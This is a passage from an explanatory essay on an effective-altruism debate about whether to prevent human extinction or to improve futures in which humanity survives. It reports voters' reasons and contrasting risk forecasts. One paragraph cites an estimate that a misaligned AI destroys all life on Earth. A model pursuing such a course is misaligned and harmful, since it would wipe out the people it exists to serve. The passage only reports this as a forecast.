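In the comments collected in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), people on both sides of the debate doubted that anyone knows how to improve futures in which humanity survives. Matt Boyd, a co-author of the New Zealand food plan, favored preventing extinction because he considered it more tractable and a necessary precondition for anything else. Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, wanted to avoid imposing present ideals on later people and thought that most moral views recommend preventing extinction. On the other side, several voters expected the future to contain so much suffering that prolonging it might do harm. Others thought that more people already worried about extinction than about bad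 futures.

Cotton-Barratt disagreed strongly with the statement but partly rejected the question, because much of the work people do affects both aims. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected that few projects clearly serve only one aim. A reader of the announcement compared the problem to a car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because it could leave you worse off if you survived. Preparedness has the same difficulty, since two people could support the same food plan but vote at opposite ends of the line, one supporting it to prevent extinction and the other to protect democracy.

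The poll shows that people who take the distant future seriously disagree about which aim to put first. It can't show which side is right, or even what experts in general believe. The voters selected themselves, most were already interested in effective altruism, and some didn't accept the organisers' definitions. One said he had ignored the footnote under which a future with surviving AI systems wouldn't count as extinction.

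Some of that disagreement comes from different forecasts. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill put the chance that intelligent life on Earth passes a point of no return towards extinction this century at roughly 1 to 5 per cent. Colbourn put the chance that a misaligned AI destroys all life on Earth at about 90 per cent unless the world stops building superintelligent systems. If Flourishing is at 10 per cent and these are the only threats to survival, a percentage point of Flourishing is worth nine or ten times as much as a percentage point of survival on MacAskill's forecast, and the same amount on Colbourn's.
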